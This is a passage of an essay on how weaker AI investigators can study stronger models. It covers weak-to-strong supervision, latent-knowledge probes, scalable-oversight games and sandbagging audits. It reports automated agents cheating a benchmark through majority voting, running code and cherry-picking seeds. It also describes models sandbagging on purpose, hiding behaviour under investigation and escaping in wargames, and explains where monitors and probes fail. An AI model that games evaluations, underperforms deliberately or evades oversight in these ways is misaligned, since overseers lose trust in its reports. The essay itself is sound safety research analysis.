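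The 90% figure also depends on the investigator being able to think of every cause. Suppose instead that it can never think of half of the causes, and that it has a 10% chance per guess of finding each of the others. The average chance per guess is still 5%, but 45 guesses now succeed only about half the time. Another thousand would barely change that, because almost all the remaining failures involve causes the investigator can't think of.

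Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find an approximately correct explanation for an unexpected behaviour. Their evidence comes from four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some prompts in its training data had been translated into English but their responses had not. When given only a description of the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 each named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case.

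These models weren't weak, and researchers had already recognised and described all four causes. The test also began with a behaviour that somebody had noticed. In AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't know what behaviour it was looking for, and it often failed even when allowed ten guesses. Repeated guessing is therefore most promising when a weak investigator already knows which behaviour it has to explain.

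### Choosing a test that could fail

An investigator can learn little from accurate results if it keeps running tests that its hypothesis is bound to pass. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game that psychologists have used since 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, that fit a hidden rule. It can then propose other sets of three and is told correctly whether each one fits.

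If the player thinks the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", it might try 8, 10 and 12, which fit. But they would also fit if the rule were "any three increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2 and 3, which break the suspected rule, would reveal the mistake.

The researchers gave 11 language models up to 45 turns each. They also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One tells the player to pick a property of its last set and try the opposite. The other has it describe both the sets that fit the rule and the sets that don't. The table shows how often four of the models found the rule when they reasoned before answering:

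| Model | Ordinary instructions | Try the opposite | Describe both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Larger Qwen models did better even though every model received truthful feedback, so good measurements don't remove the need for ability. But with better instructions, the 8B model scored nearly as high as the 32B model did with ordinary ones. The better instructions were less reliable when models answered without reasoning first. In that mode, asking the 32B model to describe both kinds lowered its success rate from 33% to 10%.

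Players investigated a rule about numbers rather than another AI model, so the game has no capability gap in the usual sense. It also combines testing hypotheses with proposing them, since a player has to think of the rule to win. The larger Qwen reasoning models succeeded more often without trying a noticeably greater share of sets that broke their own hypotheses, so their advantage may have come from thinking of better rules.

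An investigator can also design a test that favors a particular result. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent that created artificial data for a study of slipping. The agent found that no method exceeded 85% accuracy on this data, although an earlier version had produced 100% accuracy, and declared the hypothesis refuted. It had considered that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the idea for reasons that didn't address it.

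Karvonen and colleagues fix the yes/no question before the agent makes any edits, so the agent can't redefine success after seeing the results, though it can still choose a bad experiment.

### What still needs judgement

Even Opus 4.6 sometimes made edits that changed more than one thing, either deliberately or by accident when editing long prompts. A judge model flagged about 10% of the claims for this reason. Roughly another 10% failed when a second agent tried to reproduce the effect from the description of the edit. A weaker investigator would probably make more of these mistakes. Software can list every word that differs between two prompts, but someone has to decide which differences could matter.

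Choosing what to measure is harder to automate. Screening took more manual work than any other step because the investigator, when given only written criteria, flagged dull and repetitive behaviours. The researchers had to revise the instructions many times and collect 185 examples.

The wording of the yes/no question can also distort the result. In the randomNum investigation, an answer counts as "no" whether it states the range correctly or never states it. If an edit had made Gemma skip its summary, the error would have appeared to vanish without Gemma understanding the function any better, and extra runs would not have corrected this.

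CHIVE's measurements also depend on Sonnet 4.6, which decides whether each answer shows the behaviour. This is easy when it only has to check whether Gemma said 9 or 11, but a classifier weaker than the target might make the same mistake every time if it had to judge whether a difficult proof is valid. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated system can repeat the same error across everything it analyses. They suggest having experts review a random sample of the explanations, such as 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks flagged.

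Interpreting a correct measurement also takes judgement. The agent considered whether Gemma misstated the range because it was reluctant to point out a bug. Asking for bugs cut the error rate from 87% to 43%, but the agent marked the hypothesis as refuted because the error was still common. That may be right about the main cause, but halving the error rate is a large effect, so another investigator could reasonably have called reluctance a partial cause.

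An investigator can't always edit a prompt to change one possible cause and nothing else. For example, a target might behave well because it suspects it is being tested, without saying so. The investigator can remove an obvious clue from the prompt, but it can't delete the suspicion, and rewriting the whole prompt changes many other things.

CHIVE also leaves out behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of answers, because the counts would be too noisy, but rare behaviours can be the most dangerous. If a target does something harmful in 1% of its answers, a sample of 30 answers has only a 26% chance of including an example.

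More capable targets may produce fewer behaviours that this method can explain. For each target, Karvonen and colleagues started from the same 4,714 prompts, kept only claims with a concrete mechanism, and balanced the true and false ones. This left 46% of the claims about Qwen3-8B, 37% for Gemma 3 27B and 33% for Qwen3.5-397B. Three models from different generations are weak evidence of a trend, and the balancing affects the percentages. But Opus 4.6 was the investigator each time, so using a weaker one would be unlikely to help.

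### Testing claims about circuits

Experiments on a target's internals follow the same logic, but it is harder to tell whether the investigator has understood the results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 explained the components of six circuits that people had already studied. The targets ranged from GPT-2 Small to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so the investigator was far stronger than all of them. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and revised its account, making about 14 tool calls on average. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

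The agent did about as well as a simpler system in which Opus received the results of a fixed set of experiments and wrote an explanation in one pass. This result could be encouraging for weak investigators, because people could choose their experiments in advance. But the scoring compared only final answers, so the agent got no credit for checking whether its explanation held for new prompts.

The published answers were also an unreliable standard. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the team checked 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An investigator that reported its evidence accurately could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with an incorrect published answer.

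Opus may also have known some of the answers already. It could list the components of a well-known GPT-2 circuit, which identifies who receives something in a sentence, and describe their roles without running any experiments. To test whether it was relying on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the data was scrambled, so it was using the evidence at least partly. A weaker model that remembers less of the literature might score lower on well-known circuits even if it were just as good at studying a new target.

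The researchers propose a check that relies on the target instead. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped every pair of heads in a circuit and used the size of the changes to score how well each investigator had grouped the heads. Scores run from −1 to 1 and are higher when heads are more interchangeable within their own group than with heads in other groups.

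Across five circuits, human experts' groups of heads scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average scores fell between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but usually worse than the experts. A weak investigator could run this check as well as a strong one, since it requires only swapping weights and measuring outputs. However, it tests only whether the heads belong together, so an investigator could group them perfectly and still be wrong about what they do.

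## What weak-to-strong supervision shows about knowledge the investigator lacks

An experiment can show a weak investigator that its explanation is wrong, but it can't supply an idea that only the target model has. Some of the best evidence about how a weaker model can draw on a stronger one's knowledge comes from research on weak-to-strong supervision, a training method in which the weaker model teaches the stronger one. These experiments have the capability gap that most interpretability experiments lack.

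### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what will happen when people have to train models that are better than they are at the task. They couldn't test this directly, so they used a small model in place of the people. Their method, developed at OpenAI, has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
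2. Train a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision.

Performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

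If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 0.75 of the gap. A student that copies all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, gets 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in training compute. The weakest supervisors were at about the level of GPT-2. Results varied a lot by task:

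| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions | More than 20% even across very large gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size |
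| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Training the student on the task's text without labels first, though it stayed far from the ceiling |

The confidence term rewards the student for standing by its own answer when the label disagrees:

loss = (1 − α) × error against the supervisor's label + α × error against the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

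In bootstrapping, the small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises an even larger one. A developer could try a similar chain of investigators. But bootstrapping helped only a little on the language questions and not at all with chatbot replies, where small gaps between models were no easier to cross than large ones.

These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the explanation for them still matters. Burns and colleagues think the student can beat its supervisor because it learned most of what it needs for the task before this training began, so the labels only have to show which of that knowledge to use. In support of this, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

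Students did learn some of their supervisors' mistakes, though. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding the peak requires correct answers, which the supervisor doesn't have.

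EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 sets of questions where there was a gap to recover. Most attempts to improve on plain training failed. Adding the confidence term beat plain training on 16 of the 21, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. EleutherAI concluded that someone would still have to verify that a student had learned the right thing, using a check more reliable than the supervisor's judgement.

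### Automated researchers with an answer key

Anthropic's Claude agents had such a check when they worked on this problem in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, so the agents were far more capable than either model they worked on. The agents proposed and tested training methods, shared their findings, and submitted the student's answers to a server that returned the performance gap recovered.

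Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and had reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days and cost about $18,000.

Their methods relied heavily on what the student already knew, which suggests that a supervisor can contribute very little and still be useful. One, which scored 0.93, starts by searching the student's activations for a direction that gives consistent verdicts when the two replies are swapped. The search requires no labels, but it doesn't show which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels. Another, which scored 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and relies on the student's own judgment in those cases.

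The agents' best method also worked on two other kinds of task, scoring 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. Anthropic reports that the next best method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved the score by 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's announcement calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it was the one that had scored 0.78.

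The agents also cheated. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On code, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others reran a method with different random seeds and kept the best results. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found, but the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so even scores obtained without cheating may be somewhat inflated.

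All this progress depended on a server that held the correct answers. Nobody will have such answers for what a new frontier model knows and its investigators don't. The same limit applies to a later project. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes agents that reduced 10 kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure. Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

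### Who ends up with the knowledge

Suppose a small model labels answers to chemistry questions with 60% accuracy, and a stronger model trained on those labels reaches 75%. The stronger model has corrected many of the small model's mistakes, but the small model is no better at chemistry than before. Where the two disagree, the small model can't determine which of them is right.

This is fine if the goal is a better student, but in an investigation the understanding has to end up in the weaker model, or at least in a test that the weaker model can run. A high performance gap recovered therefore shows that a strong model can contain the right answer in a form that imperfect labels can bring out, but not that a weak investigator could find out what its target has learned.

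The developer could let the trained student answer the investigator's questions. But the student is as strong as the target, so the investigator would have to accept its answers on trust, as with an explainer made from the target.

A weak model can also help a strong one without labelling anything. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticised a strong model's answer, and the strong model then revised it. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of a set of 60 competition maths problems, but its criticism raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two correct answers.

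The gain was larger on a test of following instructions, where a 3.8-billion-parameter critic advised a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. With 16 attempts per question, the share of questions the strong model got right at least once rose from 77.8% to 90.8%. But it also rose to 88.0% when the researchers reused criticism that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. Much of the benefit may have come from having the strong model re-examine its answers.

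Criticism like this is easy to provide because the critic doesn't need to know the answer. The comment "You may have missed a condition" can help a strong model that knows which conditions matter, but an investigator that writes the same thing in its report has found out nothing about the target. The training method that Jin and colleagues built on these results also uses correct answers to filter out bad criticism.

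### Labelling only the easy cases

A linear probe can connect weak supervision to interpretability. It multiplies each number in a layer's activations by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total might mean "this statement is true". Training a probe requires examples with known answers, so a weak investigator could label the cases it can judge, train a probe on them, and apply it to cases it can't judge. The investigator wouldn't need to understand the harder cases, because the probe would read the target's own answer from its activations.

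Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether this works when the target gives wrong answers. They trained eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which produced 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the name Alice appears in the prompt, but makes a systematic mistake if the name is Bob. On addition questions with Bob in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so it marks 25 + 31 = 66 as true and 25 + 31 = 56 as false.

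The hardest test trained the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The training data contained no wrong answers, so the probe could have learned to detect either the true answer or the answer the model was about to output, which differ only for Bob.

The best probes mostly detected what is true. Mallen and colleagues measured how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. On Bob's hard questions, a probe that followed Bob's mistakes averaged 0.53, and the ceiling, taken from Alice's hard questions, was 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, scoring about 0.79. When the probe didn't also have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones, the method recovered 89%.

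The same method recovered 92% of the gap for judging the sentiment of a text and 88% for multiplication, but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. An investigator would not know in advance how well the method would work on a given subject.

Results also depended on the layer probed. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers were less predictable, perhaps because those layers prepare the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well on the easy questions as it did at its best layer. A weak investigator could choose a layer this way without knowing the answers to any of the hard questions.

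A few trustworthy labels were valuable. One method searches without labels for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. It recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers ran it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% on all the questions, including those the model was answering wrongly.

EleutherAI's results with probes were less encouraging. When it repeated the weak-to-strong experiment, probes trained on the strong model's activations with the weak model's labels generally did worse than the strong model did when trained directly on those labels. The Alice result may have been better because the labels on her easy questions were all correct, while the weak model's labels had mistakes throughout. If so, a weak investigator should label only the few cases it is sure about.

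The investigator would then need to know which cases those are. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that limits on what a strong student can learn depend partly on the weak model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. An investigator that is confident but wrong about the cases it considers easy would train a probe to reproduce its errors.

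Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers without working out the right ones. They recorded what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. But every prompt with a wrong answer also contained Bob's name, so the detector may have been picking up an effect of the name.

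The truth was probably easier to read from the quirky models' activations than it would be from a frontier model's. The researchers had trained the quirky models to answer correctly for Alice, which could have made the truth stand out. People could also answer the hard questions, since otherwise nobody could have scored the probes.

Later work on hidden knowledge has a similar limitation. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Both black-box methods and methods that read the model's activations recovered it. This is encouraging for finding secrets that the investigator could recognise, but the result may not extend to concepts it has never encountered.

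### A reader that learns what the investigator would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, describes how training on easy cases could fail. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted video looks good.

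Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering. So the developers train a reporter, an extra part that reads the AI's internals and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations, where people can be sure of the answer, and hope its answers stay truthful in complicated ones.

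Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

| Reporter | How it answers | A theft that no person could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Finds what the AI represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms | "The diamond is gone." |
| Human simulator | Works out what a person would believe after watching the video | "The diamond is still there." |

If people make mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator does better than a model that answers truthfully, because it also predicts the mistakes. The two would do equally well if all the labels were correct.

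Collecting harder examples solves only part of this problem. A person could tamper with the camera and then label the result using knowledge that other viewers lack. Such examples would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the most careful viewer possible, who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that learning to explain something may take far more computing power than learning to predict it.

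Another response is to make training favour simpler reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator only has to look things up. But as the AI becomes more advanced and its concepts move further from human ones, the translator becomes more complicated while the human simulator stays the same size. If the AI represents the vault as an enormous collection of particles, for example, the translator needs a long definition even for "diamond".

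If a weak investigator's judgements supply the training labels, the reporter has to simulate that investigator instead of a person, and a small model may be simpler to simulate. If so, a weaker investigator would make the wrong kind of reporter easier to learn and would also be less able to notice that this had happened.

Comparing the reporter's answers across similar situations is more promising. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, its answers are suspect. A weak investigator could run this comparison as a counterfactual experiment. But a reporter could also learn to give consistent false answers, so the comparison doesn't guarantee honesty either.

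Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can imagine any plausible case in which it fails, so their argument shows that training on easy cases isn't guaranteed to work, but gives little indication of how often it would fail. Mallen and colleagues' probes usually tracked the truth when they could have tracked the model's output instead, and Burns and colleagues' larger students copied fewer mistakes. Both results suggest that training often finds something like the direct translator in current models.

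Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this. Their students may have had no easy way to imitate a small model's errors, but future models will probably be very good at representing what people think. The students had also learned from text by people who could do the tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. A superhuman model's knowledge could be harder to reach.

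The difficulty gets worse if the AI has no concept that corresponds to the investigator's, which Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. For example, an AI might predict social changes using principles that never refer to what individual people want. An investigator that asked what those people want would be asking for something the AI never computed. This fits one of the two accounts of why larger targets are difficult, in which the parts are too hard for the investigator, however many copies of it there are. Christiano and colleagues worry most about concepts so messy that a person wouldn't recognise them as concepts.

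Still, the questions that matter most for safety may be fairly ordinary. The vault's owner needs to know whether the diamond is there, not how the thief fooled the camera. Likewise, a weak investigator could ask only about consequences it understands, provided it can get an honest reporter.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An investigator may be able to learn some of the target's concepts. One example comes from chess, where AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, is much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

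AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. To find candidate concepts, the researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along continuations it rejected. They looked for directions that were consistently stronger along the preferred continuation and that used as few activations as possible. They could treat each such direction as a possible concept without having to name it.

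To filter out useless candidates, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play the moves associated with it. They trained this version on positions that strongly involved the concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared the remaining concepts with human games and removed 27.1% of those for not being new enough.

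The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

This result is encouraging, but the study was small. The grandmasters solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, so the later ones might have been easier for a particular player. They may also have improved partly from getting used to the format. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) describe the human study as preliminary and the result as a proof of concept.

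The grandmasters are weaker than AlphaZero, but they know chess extremely well, and the new concepts may have been only slightly beyond what they already understood. A small investigator studying a frontier model could be much further behind. The earlier version of AlphaZero had the advantage of being the same kind of network at an earlier stage of training. An unrelated investigator might learn less from the same examples.

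The teaching filter could be useful well beyond chess. It tests whether the weaker party has learned a concept by checking what it can now do, so nobody has to judge whether a description sounds right. A developer could show an investigator examples of a feature along with what the target did, then ask it to predict the target's behaviour in new cases. If its predictions improve, the investigator has learned something about the target, even if it can't describe what it learned. If they don't improve, the concept may be too hard for it, or the examples may have been poor.

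AlphaZero's moves also made learning easy to measure. For most of a language model's knowledge, there is no single best answer to compare with, and even if the investigator learned to give the same answers as the target, that wouldn't show that those answers are right.

### Explanations written for a weaker reader

The researchers had to extract AlphaZero's concepts from its activations because it can't use language, but a language model could help to explain itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a long conversation in which the model infers what its user understands and adapts its explanations to that. One hope is that people could learn concepts from these conversations that no person has yet.

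A weak investigator could be the user in such a conversation. A target that can identify what the investigator is missing could choose better examples than the investigator could ask for. This would help most when the investigator doesn't know what to look for. Kim and colleagues assume that the target cooperates. They acknowledge that their approach gives up some completeness in exchange for interaction and is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive.

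They also expect such conversations to be hard to evaluate, because the result depends on the person as well as the model. Evaluation could be easier with an AI investigator, because a developer can restore it to its state before the conversation, give one copy the target's explanation and another copy nothing, and compare how well the copies predict the target's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3.5-397B showed that explanations can help weak predictors and still contain serious errors, so better predictions wouldn't prove that everything in the explanation was true.

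*Split Personality Training* (2026) accesses a target's knowledge in another way, by training a second persona inside the target. Like an explainer made from the target, the persona can use the model's internal states directly but may not be trustworthy.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, mostly to get the answer right and not to help a reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful this reasoning is to weaker models. They collected 84,000 examples from 12 reasoning models on three tasks. They then gave weaker models unfinished reasoning and checked whether those models could complete the task from there. They call this measure transfer utility.

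The best-performing models and those that reasoned most concisely ranked among the lowest. A strong model may skip steps that it can do without but a weaker reader needs. If this trend continues, weak investigators will get the least help from the reasoning of frontier models, even though they need more help with those models than with others.

Transfer utility also predicted how well weak models could verify reasoning in maths and logic problems, where each step depends on the previous ones. The connection was weaker for reasoning that relied on facts. This makes sense because a weak model can follow a clearly written step but can't confirm a fact it doesn't know, however clearly the stronger model states it.

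Developers could train their models to write reasoning that weaker models can use. They would need to reward it deliberately, since Roytburg and colleagues found that open-source reward models' scores didn't track transfer utility. But this training could make the reasoning easier to follow without making it a better account of how the model reached its answer. Qwen3-8B's reasoning about *Phineas and Ferb*, for example, was easy to follow but misleading.

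## When the target conceals or resists

If a target hides a behaviour whenever it seems to be under investigation, more samples only measure the hiding more precisely. A target that is merely complicated doesn't react to being studied this way. Gemma, for example, misstated the range of the randomNum function whether or not anyone was investigating, so more samples gave a better measurement. A target that hides its behaviour can also be harder to investigate the more capable it is, because it may be better at working out what the investigator is looking for. The investigator then has to be able to keep up with the target as well as do the task.

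### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer, which is usually the weaker model, and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They gave each language model two ratings for each game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the opponent. The ratings use the Elo system from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400</sup>)

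If the overseer and its opponent have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer's chance is about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game. To connect them to general ability, the researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and proposed a line with a flat stretch at each end:

| General ability (g) | Rating in the game |
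|---|---|
| Up to g<sub>1</sub> | E<sub>1</sub>, the lowest level |
| Between g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub> | E<sub>1</sub> + α(g − g<sub>1</sub>) |
| g<sub>2</sub> or more | E<sub>2</sub>, the highest level |

α is the number of game rating points a model gains for each extra point of general ability. Below g<sub>1</sub>, a model is too weak to play at all. Above g<sub>2</sub>, it plays as well as the game allows, as most adults do at noughts and crosses. In a simple counting game, models' ratings roughly followed this pattern, though some weaker models deviated from it.

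The upper plateau helps a weak investigator on tasks with a low g<sub>2</sub>, because a far more capable investigator would do no better at them. Editing a prompt and counting the answers may be such a task. The lower plateau corresponds to a minimum ability, which Qwen-3-Coder-30B seemed to lack when it tried to explain tiny networks.

### Four games and a chain of overseers

Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a developer uses a trusted weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one. That model then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

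The last column below is the paper's estimate for nested oversight when the target is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's job | Who benefited from more general ability | Nested success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player who is secretly against them | Both sides, but overseers more | 13.5% |
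| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw that another model put into a program | Mostly the opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | The overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other rates but barely better than guessing, since a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. The other three rates are close to the 9% from the Elo formula, but this is partly a coincidence, because the 9% assumes a 400-point gap in game ratings and the three rates assume a 400-point gap in general ability. In Wargames, the opponent's rating hardly rose with its general ability, so the low rate is probably due more to the game being hard for overseers than to the gap in ability.

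The Backdoor Code estimate is hard to reconcile with the games the models played, in which even the strongest opponents did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, so it may depend on opponents stronger than any the researchers tested. More capable models also produced working flaws more often, but were no better at hiding them from the overseer.

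A chain can make oversight more likely to succeed if the game favours the overseers, but not otherwise. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to both sides' game ratings, and neither side has an advantage when their general ability is equal. With a gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed only 6% of the time. Now suppose that overseers have a 400-point advantage at equal ability and the gap is 800. A single step still succeeds 9% of the time, but a whole chain of two steps succeeds 25% of the time, four steps 33%, and eight steps 27%.

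The calculation also assumes the steps are independent. If each model in the chain learned from the one below it, a mistake at the bottom could carry through to the top.

None of the four games let the overseer look at its opponent's activations. Doing so could improve the overseer's odds, because a model that controls what it writes may have much less control over what it computes while writing. If reading activations added 400 points to an overseer's game rating, a 9% chance of winning would become 50%. It might add nothing if the overseer couldn't interpret what it read. Unlike these overseers, a real investigator can also restart the target as often as it likes, and the target won't remember the earlier attempts. The games are best seen as estimates for an overseer that has to judge from text alone, usually in a single encounter.

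### Looking for models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberately doing worse than one could, for example on a test of dangerous abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators can detect it. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. Another team of the same size had to work out which ones, with help from AI agents that read the models' answers. The investigators could compare the five models with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a weaker model they knew to be harmless.

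In the first phase, the investigators had 160 hours of work between them. They could read answers, vary the prompts, and apply linear probes to the models' activations to look for signs of deception. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to the harmless ones, and support each accusation with clear evidence.

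| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging after phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on computer security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the investigators were right only about Oak. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After the second, they were right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak. The rules probably encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence, but they would have done badly even without exaggerating.

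Black-box evidence misled them most. Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes. Varying the prompts didn't help, because harmless models sometimes improved as much as the sandbagging ones, even when the prompts had nothing to do with the task.

The false alarms are as worrying as the misses. Yew was the investigators' own harmless Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. They found it suspicious because they expected a model of that size to do better. An AI agent took Baobab's 49.9% accuracy as a sign that the model was aiming for a score that looked neither too weak nor too strong. A weak investigator would be especially prone to this kind of error if it can't tell whether its target is unable to do a task or isn't trying.

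The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped run the project, describes white-box methods as significantly more promising than black-box ones. The probes gave Cedar, and no other model, consistently high deception scores on many tests. If the investigators had relied on the probes, they would have made somewhat better predictions, but they weren't sure what the probes were detecting. Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives set the probes off. Maple's scores looked high only because the investigators compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations. The probes didn't work at all on Oak, as the investigators discovered when they asked it to underperform and its deception scores stayed the same.

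A weak investigator could copy that last check without understanding how the probe works. It would only need a situation in which the right reading is known.

Training was the most effective method. The investigators trained the target on one example of a stronger Claude model solving a task. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, with larger gains where it had been underperforming more. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's security challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Oak had been hiding only about 13 points, so the method can reveal that a model is sandbagging but still give a poor estimate of how much. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points, so the investigators continued to suspect it.

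A developer that only wants to know what its model can do may not care why the score went up. It could train every model this way before testing, and a weak investigator could run the training and count the results. But someone still has to supply a correct example, which will be difficult for tasks that only the target can do. The two sandbagging models may also have been easier to restore than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

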